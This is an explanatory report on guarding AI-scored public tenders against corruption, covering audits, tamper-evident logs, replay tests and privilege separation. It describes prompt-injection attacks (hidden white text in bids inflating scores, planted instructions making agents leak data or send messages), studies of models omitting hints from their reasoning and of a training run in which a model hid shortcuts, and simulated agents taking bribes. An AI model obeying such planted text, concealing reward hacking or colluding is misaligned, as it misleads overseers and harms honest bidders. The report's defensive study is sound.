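Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Inviting them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40 percent but had little effect on the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because villagers were checking their own pay. Losing bidders have a similar personal interest in checking a tender, which is a good reason to show them the records.

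Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks checking accounts and public works. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found that corruption was 8 percent lower in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. In the paper's model of mayors' behaviour, fear of legal consequences explains 72 percent of the fall. The audits did not reduce mismanagement, so they seem to have made officials more honest but no more competent.

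The 8 percent figure is the effect of a past audit when the risk of another is uncertain. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the Brazilian auditors warned 120 municipalities a year in advance that 30 of them would be audited. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

Auditors can be corrupt too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, often for less than it would have cost to take the measurements. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

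Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. The new rules made such reports 80 percent less likely, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

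### Whom the audit deters now

A language model does not fear an audit, but the people around it may.

| Who might be deterred | What the record could expose | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Hidden text in the original bid | The contract, a fine or access to later tenders |
| Operator's staff and managers | A change to the instructions shortly before a tender | Their jobs, or their freedom if they took a bribe |
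| Officer who reviews the scores | A score she changed without a good reason | Her job |
| Developer | An unannounced update that shifted the scores | The town's business, and perhaps that of other customers |

The developer is the hardest to deter with an audit trail, because the town can record which version of the system it used but can't see what changed inside it.

These people also have to know about the audit in advance. The town could announce in the tender notice that it keeps every original file and that outsiders will examine some decisions. If the operator picked and paid those outsiders, they would have the same incentive to please it that Gujarat's auditors had with the factories. A national audit office could instead assign the outsiders at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat one in five of their checks.

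If auditors find an honest mistake in an AI official's instructions, the town can correct it for every later tender. Audits of Brazilian municipalities did not have this benefit.

### What the record must contain

The town needs to store more than the bid and its score.

| What to store | What an auditor would miss without it |
|---|---|
| The original file and the exact text the software extracted from it | Hidden text, which a printout leaves out |
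| The exact version of the model | An update, if the product's name stayed the same |
| The standing instructions, the criteria and any register entries the model read | A sentence or an entry that somebody changed |
| The settings, such as how much randomness the model uses | Whether the score was typical or a lucky draw |
| Every output, including discarded ones | Staff who ran the model repeatedly until their favourite won |
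| Every human change, with a name, a time and a reason | Whether the officer or the model chose the final score |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, parameters, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether the logs record calls to outside models and which version responded. This matters for any town whose scoring software sends bids to a commercial model.

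The record is harder to assemble when several AI agents share the work. If one agent extracts prices, another checks certificates and a third scores quality, no single log contains the whole decision, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. The town would have to give each bid one case number that every agent uses.

An administrator who can edit the log could erase the evidence against himself. A common protection uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. The administrator could still do that, so the town should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. If he then alters an earlier entry, the log will no longer match the hash that the outside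 body holds.

### Running a decision again

With a complete record, an auditor can use replay, which means running a decision again with one thing changed. Suppose she finds a line of white text in the winning bid for the school roof. She would proceed in four steps:

1. She runs the stored bid 25 times without changes, and it averages 37 points for quality. If this were far from the score on file, the record would be incomplete or somebody would have altered it.
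2. She deletes the white line and runs the bid another 25 times. The average drops to 30.
3. She checks whether chance could explain the gap. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of more than about 1.1 points between the averages is unlikely to be luck.
4. She recalculates the ranking. If the runner-up was fewer than 7 points behind in total, the white line probably decided the contract.

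She should also delete a harmless passage of the same length, in case the model reacts to any change in the text. If several passages are suspect, she has to remove them together as well as one at a time. Two hidden instructions may each be enough to raise the score, and deleting only one would then make no difference.

An auditor can also use replay to check the operator. She can rerun the decision with the same bid but last month's instructions. If a different firm wins, she can ask who changed the instructions and why.

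The method shows what a passage did to the score, but not who put it there or whether it was true. An invented list of past projects would raise the score in the same way as a real one. The method also doesn't help much with open persuasion, because that may run through the entire bid. The town also needs access to the same model, because a newer one might ignore an instruction that changed the old one's score. The developer may have withdrawn the old model by the time a court hears the case.

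A court may not need a replay to punish someone for submitting hidden text, since the Pará ruling treated filing it as a wrong in itself. But a town deciding whether to cancel a contract has good reason to find out whether the hidden text changed the result.

### Auditing a model that stays secret

A body that uses the same instructions every year can't simply publish them after the deadline, because later applicants could exploit them. But outsiders still need a way to check its decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way for a research funder to prove that it used its model and scoring guide while keeping both secret.

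The design relies on a sealed area inside a computer's processor, known as a trusted execution environment. Even the computer's administrator can't read or change what happens there. The processor can also sign a statement of what software it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. An application for a grant would go through five stages:

1. **Intake.** Software computes a hash of the original file, then removes everything a reader would not see and screens the rest for commands. It writes down anything suspicious and computes a second hash, of the cleaned text.
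2. **Launch.** The sealed area loads the model, the scoring guide and the instructions. The processor signs a hash of them all, and an outside verifier compares it with a list of approved hashes that the funder published earlier. The verifier can detect a swapped scoring guide without reading either version.
3. **Scoring.** The sealed area confirms that it has received the cleaned text from the first stage. The model then produces its scores and justifications.
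4. **Signing.** Before anything leaves the sealed area, the system signs a bundle that contains the scores, the time and the hashes of the file, the cleaned text and the model's full input.
5. **Logging.** The bundle goes into a log in which later changes or deletions are detectable. A human panel reads the scores alongside the application, makes the funding decision and records where it disagrees with the model.

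A rejected applicant could take the bundle to an appeals board. The board could confirm that the funder had used the approved model and scoring guide on the right file, and that nobody had altered the scores afterwards.

Bicakci acknowledges that a scoring guide that favours one university would pass every check, because the system would apply it faithfully, and that new kinds of hidden instruction may get through the screening. The guarantee also depends on the chip manufacturer and on whoever maintains the list of approved hashes. A funder that maintains the list itself can approve its own corrupt changes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian.

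The design has other gaps. The funder could run an application ten times and log only the bundle it liked, unless the sealed area also numbered its runs. The bundle stores the application only as hashes, which an auditor can't run through a model, so the funder would also have to keep the files to make a replay possible. The intake stage keeps only readable text and headings, so a roofing firm's drawings would never reach the model.

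Bicakci reports no working version, and the cost of running a large model this way has not yet been measured. The design makes more sense for a grant scheme that receives thousands of similar applications every year than for a single tender.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, the logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. According to the reference page *Article 12*, the duty starts in December 2027 for Annex III uses, the same month as the oversight duty in Article 14, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

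The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a system that assesses benefit claims, the article does not mention the model version, the instructions or the exact text the model read. An agency could probably record much less than an auditor needs and still argue that it had complied.

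*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to the system and oversee it. On that reading, the log should also show what the officer saw and what she did with it. This would also help an anti-corruption auditor, who needs to know whether an officer reviewed a score before signing off on it.

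Users of high-risk systems have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the company BAUER GROUP's compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*. Six months is far too short for corruption cases. In 2026, Albanian investigators were still tracing payments from March 2024 in the AKSHI case. A public body should keep its records for as long as someone could challenge the decision or prosecutors could bring charges.

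Annex III doesn't cover public procurement, so the town would probably have to write any logging requirement for its bid scorer into its own rules.

### Why the model's reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. If it records that the model followed a hidden instruction to give full marks, an auditor has strong evidence that the instruction affected the score. But the instruction may have raised the score even if the reasoning discusses only insulation and warranties.

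Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When the hints changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent of the time. Both models are old now, but later evidence from Google shows that training can make the problem worse.

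*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

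*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the company's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run, so the model was cheating more while its reasoning looked cleaner. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the cleaner-looking reasoning. The first run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

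A town that buys a finished model can't tell whether something similar happened in training. The town could also cause the problem itself by having a contractor train the model further and reward it for justifications that auditors find convincing.

The written reasons are still worth storing, because the auditor can check any page references in them against the bid. To find out what affected the score, she should rely on replay.

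### How many decisions to audit

A careful audit takes time, so a large public body can check only a sample of its decisions. If a share *m* of decisions is manipulated and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of decisions are manipulated, an auditor who examines 50 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If she examines 150, the chance is 95 percent. These figures assume that she recognises every manipulated decision she examines and that there are many more decisions than audits. The total number of decisions then hardly matters, so 150 audits are about as effective in an agency with 100,000 cases as in one with 10,000.

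The results are much worse if she overlooks half of the manipulated decisions, or if manipulation is rarer.

| Share manipulated | Share she recognises | Chance with 50 audits | Chance with 150 audits | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 64% | 95% | About 150 |
| 2% | Half | 39% | 78% | About 300 |
| 0.2% | All | 10% | 26% | About 1,500 |

A clean result also needs careful reading. If 150 audits find nothing, as many as 2 percent of the decisions could still be manipulated.

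An audit can find one case without deterring others. If the auditor checks 150 decisions out of 10,000, each dishonest submitter has only a 1.5 percent chance of being picked. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction had a 2 percent chance of winning a €200,000 profit. Random audits alone would deter that firm only if the sanction exceeded about €267,000. Screening every file for hidden text is cheaper and much more likely to catch the submitter.

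Random audits are better suited to catching the operator. A corrupt sentence in the standing instructions affects every decision made under them, so a handful of audits would include affected decisions. But the scores in those decisions may all look reasonable, so the auditor must compare the instructions on file with the version the town approved.

The operator should not choose the sample or know it in advance. Brazil chooses which municipalities to audit by public lottery, and its auditors then check a random selection of projects that they can't change. A public body could hold a similar lottery after its decisions are final, and also audit every very large contract. A small town that awards 40 contracts a year does not need a lottery, because it can have all of them audited.

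## Separation of powers and duties

Separation of duties means that no person or system can complete a transaction alone. It can stop a corrupt transaction earlier than an audit, which usually comes after officials have signed the contract. Suppose one officer orders a school roof, a second confirms that the builders have finished it, and a third pays the invoice. If the first officer wants to enrich a friend by ordering a roof that nobody will build, she needs a colleague to falsely confirm that the work was done.

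Bookkeepers separated duties long before computers. The rule entered computer security in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published "A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy". Military systems mainly protected secrets, so they controlled who could read a file. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error, so they needed to control who could change a record and how. In their model, staff can change important data only through approved programs, and a person who approves a program may not run it on real data. The paper prompted a workshop in Massachusetts that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

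In the town, the employee who writes the scoring model's instructions should therefore not also run the bids through it. Clark and Wilson accepted that the rule fails if the people involved collude, and suggested choosing them at random to make collusion harder.

### When two officials share a bribe

The simplest version of the rule is the "four eyes" principle, which requires two people to approve a decision. If each of two officials would agree to a corrupt deal 25 percent of the time, and they decided independently, both would agree only about 6 percent of the time.

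Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich, who played bribers and officials for ten rounds. A briber could offer up to 12 units of money, and the official received three times the amount offered. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

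In some versions, two officials had to agree. If they still disagreed after a second vote and a one-minute online chat, the honest option took effect. But corrupt deals became more common, succeeding 25 percent of the time with one official, 42 percent with two who split the bribe, and 47 percent with two who each received the full amount.

Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at working out that returning favours is profitable over ten rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public. Each official could have vetoed the deal, but a veto does little to prevent corruption when the official who holds it also profits from the deal.

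The experiment left out much of what makes a second official useful. Nobody could report a partner or get caught, and the same people stayed together for all ten rounds. Only 12 to 24 groups played each version. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes in a repeated game. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* gives the four-eyes principle as one of six examples of anti-corruption practices that can be costly, useless or harmful.

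A second person seems to help more as a monitor than as a partner. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and punish it.

This makes an AI system seem like a good second checker for a human officer. It has no use for a share of a bribe, and it doesn't have to stay on good terms with her for the next ten years. Problems arise when the town also replaces the officer with an AI system, so that one model checks another.

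### Why two models can fail together

Suppose each of two checkers misses a manipulated bid with probability *p*. The chance that both miss it is

joint failure = p² + ρp(1−p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. At 0, one checker's failure reveals nothing about the other's, and at 1 they always fail on the same bids. The first term is the chance that two independent checkers both fail. The second term is the extra overlap that comes from having the same weaknesses. If each checker misses 5 percent of manipulated bids, the formula gives these results:

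| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss the bid | Chance that the second misses a bid the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.16 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 42% |
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

The three middle values are the lowest, average and highest correlations between pairs of models in an experiment from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). At a correlation of 0.60, adding a second checker reduces the failure rate from 5 percent to 3.1 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if the second checker were independent.

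Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Because the models' errors were correlated, the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same level of correlation would not raise this figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

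Buying models from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the models.

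These correlations come from ambiguous sentences on which each model was wrong about a third of the time. Nobody was trying to fool the models, so the correlation on manipulated bids could be higher or lower. The table shows how much correlation matters, but a town can't use it to work out its own risk.

Other studies measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this happened 60 percent of the time on one large set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. This 60 percent is not the ρ in the formula, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. But it matters for a town that treats agreement as confirmation, because two models that both score a bad bid 38 out of 40 look more convincing than two that make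 different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. They found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to scoring bids.

Better models therefore don't remove the problem. If each checker misses only 1 percent of manipulated bids but the correlation between their misses stays at 0.6, about 0.6 percent get past both. That is 60 times the rate for independent checkers, compared with 12 times when each misses 5 percent.

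Attacks can also carry over between models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that planted instructions that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for those that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. If most attacks that beat the town's strongest model also beat its second-strongest, the second one adds little protection. Li and colleagues found very large differences in how well AI reviewers resisted hidden instructions, so a town with one weak checker may gain more from replacing it than from adding another.

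### Choosing checkers that fail differently

The town can make its checks more independent by combining different kinds of checkers. White text in a bid does not affect an officer who reads the printed copy, because she can't see it. Ordinary software can add up prices and look for a firm in the company register, and the bid's wording can't change how it does either task. To keep her judgment independent, the officer still has to score the bid before she sees the model's score.

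A town can also estimate the correlation between its own checkers' errors. Suppose it plants faults in 200 old bids, and each of two checkers misses 10 of them. If 6 of the missed bids are the same, the correlation is about 0.58 and the second checker adds little. If none are the same, the second checker adds a great deal. Six shared misses are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that the two checkers are nearly redundant.

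Independent checkers raise more false alarms than correlated ones. If each checker wrongly flags 5 percent of honest bids, two independent checkers together flag almost 10 percent of them, while two with a correlation of 0.6 flag about 7 percent. Someone has to review the flagged bids, so the town should include that work when it compares the cost of a second model with the cost of a person.

### Keeping the reader away from the controls

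A town can also limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the basic principle that once an AI agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an attack on an agent without such limits. While reading public messages on GitHub, where programmers share code, the agent found instructions to copy data from private projects into a public one. It followed them, and could do so because its login gave it access to all the projects.

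Several designs split the work so that the part that reads outside documents can't act. In CaMeL, a well-known example (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), one model plans the steps from the user's request without seeing the outside documents, and another reads the documents but has no tools. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before any action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and enforces its rules with ordinary software.

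In the school roof tender, such a design could work like this:

1. The town fixes the steps before anyone opens a bid.
2. A reader model receives one bid at a time and fills in a form with set fields, such as the price, the warranty and a score for each criterion. It can't send emails, make payments, see rival bids or change the steps.
3. Ordinary software checks the form and calculates the ranking. It takes the bank account from the official register, never from the bid.
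4. An officer approves the result, and a separate system sends the award letter.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested separation of duties with an email assistant. They used 22,899 malicious emails from an earlier competition, most of them designed to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. Of these, 649 worked on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then split the work between one agent that read emails and another that sent them, with the sender seeing only the reader's summaries.

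| Design | Attacks that still worked, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that reads and sends | 649 |
| One agent that must first write a structured summary | 92 |
| Separate reader and sender | 2 |
| Separate reader and sender, with structured summaries | 0 |

The separation provided most of the protection. In the last design, material from 63.7 percent of the attacks still got into the summaries, but it did no damage because the sender did not act on it. The attackers had written their emails for a different system, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive the summary. The finding of zero successful attacks therefore shows that the design stops old attacks, but not that it would stop new ones, which a firm with a contract at stake could write.

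Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, offers firmer evidence in the form of computer-checked proofs. One result covers a system that permanently gives up every tool a planted instruction could use, no later than when it first reads untrusted material. Under certain conditions, such as each planted instruction triggering only one action, the instruction can't make the system leak anything that it would not also have revealed in normal work. If the system reads an email before giving up its tools, an instruction in the email can act in between.

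Dongol also shows why the wording of an approval matters. In one example, Alice approves a reply, and the system treats this as permission to send one message. A planted instruction uses that permission to send her private data, so her reply is never sent. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the private data is not sent. A procurement officer should likewise approve "pay €40,000 to this account for this invoice" rather than "make the payment", which leaves the amount and recipient open.

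None of these measures protects the score itself. Dongol's proofs concern leaks, and he notes that a document can still corrupt an answer even when the model reading it has no tools. In the tender, a corrupted answer is what the bidder wants. The reader model can't send the firm money, but it can still give the bid 39 out of 40. In the Spanish experiment with aid applications, a restricted design would probably have stopped the attacks that sent files to the wrong office or inserted false payment details, but it would have done much less to prevent false summaries.

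### What restricted designs cost

The main drawback is that a system following fixed steps can't adapt to what it reads. An application for emergency aid might mention a child in danger, which a good caseworker would report at once. A reader model that can only fill in fields can't report the danger unless somebody thought to add a field for it.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 works on defences and found that most could not support tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Thirty-three of the 41 needed extra computing, and 18 of those relied heavily on another language model. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every action is perfectly secure by his definition, so a buyer has to test separately whether a system does its job.

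*Twin Agent* (2026) tries to recover some of the lost flexibility by using two agents. One explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to the other, which acts on them. A limit on the length of the hints sets the balance between safety and usefulness. In tests, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks, but it has no formal guarantee.

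These drawbacks should matter less for tenders than for most tasks, because the law already fixes most of the steps and tenders are partly meant to treat every bid the same way. Emergency aid is a worse fit, and an office that handles it may prefer a system that only sorts applications for people to read.

Two agents with separate permissions may not provide two independent checks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* describes a team in which one agent approves payments and another makes them. The core of the operating system controls which of the bank's functions each agent can reach, so neither can do the other's job, whatever it has read. This separation of duties is strong because it doesn't rely on the agents' good behaviour. But if both agents run on the same model and see the same forged invoice, the first may well approve it and the second pay it.

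### A simulated government

Vedanta and Kumaraguru ran the largest test of separated powers among AI agents, a simulation covering 28,112 transcript segments. They gave models the roles of 21 to 28 government institutions under three invented systems. The first concentrates power in a central planning state. The second is a mixed economy with an elected parliament and social partners such as a labour council. The third separates the executive, the legislature and the courts, as in the United States. The table gives the share of runs with at least one case of "core corruption", such as bribery. The averages are unweighted means of the cells.

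| Model | Central planning | Mixed economy | Separated branches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% | 93% |
| Average | 74% | 57% | 72% | |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt in nearly every run. The table only partly supports this. Across all six models, the averages for the three structures differ by 17 percentage points, while the averages for the models differ by 77. If only Claude and GPT-5 mini are included, structure makes the larger difference, at 36 points compared with 26. But if the two smallest Qwen models, which also had some runs without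 corruption, are added back, the choice of model again makes a much larger difference.

Each cell is also based on only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's 60 percent under separated branches is 6 runs out of 10, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. The difference between that result and Claude's zero under the mixed economy is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5 mini's difference between 75 and 30 percent could easily be.

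Vedanta and Kumaraguru's explanation for the highest rates is also weak. They suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm the institutions around them, but under the mixed economy, the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) committed severe core corruption in every run, while the one with 9 billion did so in half of them. Claude and GPT-5 mini had much lower rates than either. Some other difference between the models, such as how their developers trained them, seems a more likely cause.

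The AI judge was Gemini 3 Flash. On a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82 percent of its corruption flags, and it flagged 74 percent of the segments they considered corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their corruption rates are, if anything, too low. That may be true for single segments, but a run counts as corrupt if even one segment is flagged, and runs averaged roughly 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 200 honest segments, more than half of all honest runs would be counted as corrupt.

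The table is not evidence against separation of powers, even though Claude did worst under separated branches. The three systems also differ in their economies and in their number of institutions. The system with separated branches has the most institutions, which gives it more chances to produce a bad segment. In each run, a single model also played every institution, so the president and the court that was supposed to restrain it were copies of the same model rather than independent office-holders.

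The simulation also measured only misconduct by the agents themselves, since nobody gave them manipulated documents. Vedanta and Kumaraguru say that light safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes and collusion, helped in some settings, but their table for comparing these safeguards contains no results. A government that wants several AI agents to restrain one another should test the exact combination of models and rules it plans to use.

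### Who should appoint, configure, run and audit

People control an AI official from outside, through its instructions, its data and other points of control, so the most important separation of duties is among those people. They have four jobs. Appointing the system means deciding what work it may do and when to end its mandate. Configuring it means writing its instructions and setting minimum scores. The other two jobs are running it from day to day and auditing the results.

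If one office grants an AI system its powers, writes its instructions, runs it and audits it, the head of that office can give the system power over a contract, add an instruction that favours a friend's firm, run the tender and then certify that everything was in order. For a national system, an IT agency could run it and leave the other three duties to other bodies.

| Job | Who could do it | What could go wrong if the IT agency did it as well |
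|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Parliament, by law | It could extend the system to contracts that interest its friends |
| Configure | The procurement authority | It could change the instructions and then hide the change |
| Audit | A national audit office that reports to parliament | It would be checking its own work |

Having different people configure and run an AI system applies Clark and Wilson's rule that a person who approves a program may not use it. It also gives each job to people who know something about it, since an IT agency, for example, has no special knowledge of what makes a good roof.

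Albania currently lacks this separation. AKSHI writes Diella's scripts, runs the system and answers to the prime minister. Prosecutors outside that chain of command opened the investigation into AKSHI's tenders, which is a good argument for keeping the audit outside it too.

Dividing a duty between two offices gives less protection if the same person controls both. The formula for two checkers also applies to two offices. Suppose, for illustration, that each office has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt, and a dishonest change needs both. If they are independent, the risk is 0.04 percent. If the same prime minister appoints and can dismiss both heads, and this produces a correlation of 0.6, the risk is about 1.2 percent. The second office then removes less than half of the risk instead of nearly all of it. This suggests that a government should worry more about who appoints the heads than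 about how many offices there are.

Schikora's results also suggest that it is risky to have the same two people approve every change to the instructions for years, because they have time to learn that they can trust each other with a bribe. The town could instead draw the second approver at random from a pool for each change, and give that person no share of the credit for finishing quickly.

Four offices can also blame one another when something goes wrong, so each job needs one named person who is responsible for it. Dividing the work can also delay urgent repairs. A sensible compromise is to let any one of the four offices suspend the system, but require two to approve any change to it. While the system is suspended, officers can score the bids by hand, which is slow but safe. The office that suspends it should have to give its reasons in writing and should not choose the officers who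 take over. Otherwise it could suspend the system when its preferred bidder was about to lose and pick officers who would favour that bidder.

A town with a dozen employees can't set up four offices. It could let the council appoint the system, have its procurement officer write the criteria, and pay a regional body to run the software for many towns. Neighbouring towns could audit one another. A yearly lottery, which would cost almost nothing, could decide which town audits which, because two towns that inspect each other every year both have a reason to be lenient.

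## Procurement rules for buying the system and for bidding to it

A dishonest official can rig a public body's purchase of an AI system like any other purchase. When buying the system, the body mainly has to guard against the supplier. Once it uses the system to evaluate bids for ordinary contracts, such as repairing a school roof, it mainly has to guard against the bidders.

### Ordinary safeguards in the first purchase

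Open competition works for software much as it does for roofs. The town can make it harder to tailor a specification to one supplier by asking for results instead of product features. For example, "flags 95 percent of the hidden instructions we plant in 200 old bids" is harder to tailor than "runs on the cloud service we already use." The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), strongly encourages federal agencies to buy AI this way.

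Existing conflict-of-interest checks also apply here. In American procurement law, the category "impaired objectivity" covers a contractor whose work includes judging its own products. A developer that sells the town a system for scoring bids and later bids for the town's contracts would be in that position.

*TRAX International Corporation* (2026) shows what a serious check involves. It is a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress and hears complaints from losing bidders. TRAX had lost a contract for support services at the White Sands missile range, and argued that the winner would test equipment made by companies linked to one of the winner's owners. The Army took sworn statements from two company officers, got a list of everything the linked companies had delivered to the Defense Department since April 2024, and asked staff at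 the range whether the winner had tested any of it under its existing contract. They found no sign that it had, and GAO accepted the result.

The town could ask its supplier for a similar list of owners, large investors and major customers, and compare it with the firms that usually bid for its contracts. It should do this before it signs, or it may pay for a scorer that has to withdraw from its most valuable tenders.

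Limits on changing a contract after award work less well. They are meant to stop a firm from winning with a low bid and then renegotiating. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets the parties change a service contract without a new tender if the change is worth less than 10 percent of the original price and less than a fixed sum, and the contract's overall nature stays the same. A free model update is worth nothing by that measure, but it could change who wins every later tender. Many contracts also promise only access to a service, so the supplier can replace the model without changing the contract.

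### Token prices and dependence on one supplier

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for a dollar. Such an offer can break the scoring of a tender. A common formula for 60 price points is

points = 60 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

If one supplier bids €1, a rival that bids €20,000 gets 0.003 points. If the supplier bids €0, the rival gets 0 points and the supplier's own score is undefined.

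According to TenderWolf, when one firm bid zero in a Brussels employment service's tender for meal vouchers, the price-scoring formula failed and the service gave both bidders full marks for price. In April 2026 Belgium's Council of State annulled the award because the service had departed from its own specifications. *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020) concerned a €0 bid to supply Slovenia's interior ministry with a legal information system. The EU's Court of Justice held that the buyer had to ask the bidder to explain its price before rejecting the bid.

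A supplier that offers a free first year often expects to earn the money back later. Suppose a rival charges €20,000 a year, and switching systems would cost the town €30,000 in new tests, instructions and training. After the free year, leaving would cost €110,000 over the next four years, including the rival's fees. The first supplier can therefore charge almost €27,500 a year before the town has a financial reason to leave. Over five years, the town could pay almost €110,000 for the "free" system, compared with €100,000 for the rival's. Asking every bidder to price the full term and the cost of leaving makes this tactic much less effective.

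A buyer can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a US appeals court backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. National preferences also leave buyers fewer suppliers to switch to, though there may be good security reasons for them. M-25-22 warns agencies against depending on a single vendor but also tells them to maximize their use of American AI. The UK government's *PPN 025* names AI, alongside steel, shipbuilding and energy infrastructure, as a critical sector for national-security purchasing.

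A plan for switching is of little use if nobody has tested it, so once a year the town could run a few old tenders through a second supplier's model and have its officers score one by hand.

### What current rules and templates demand

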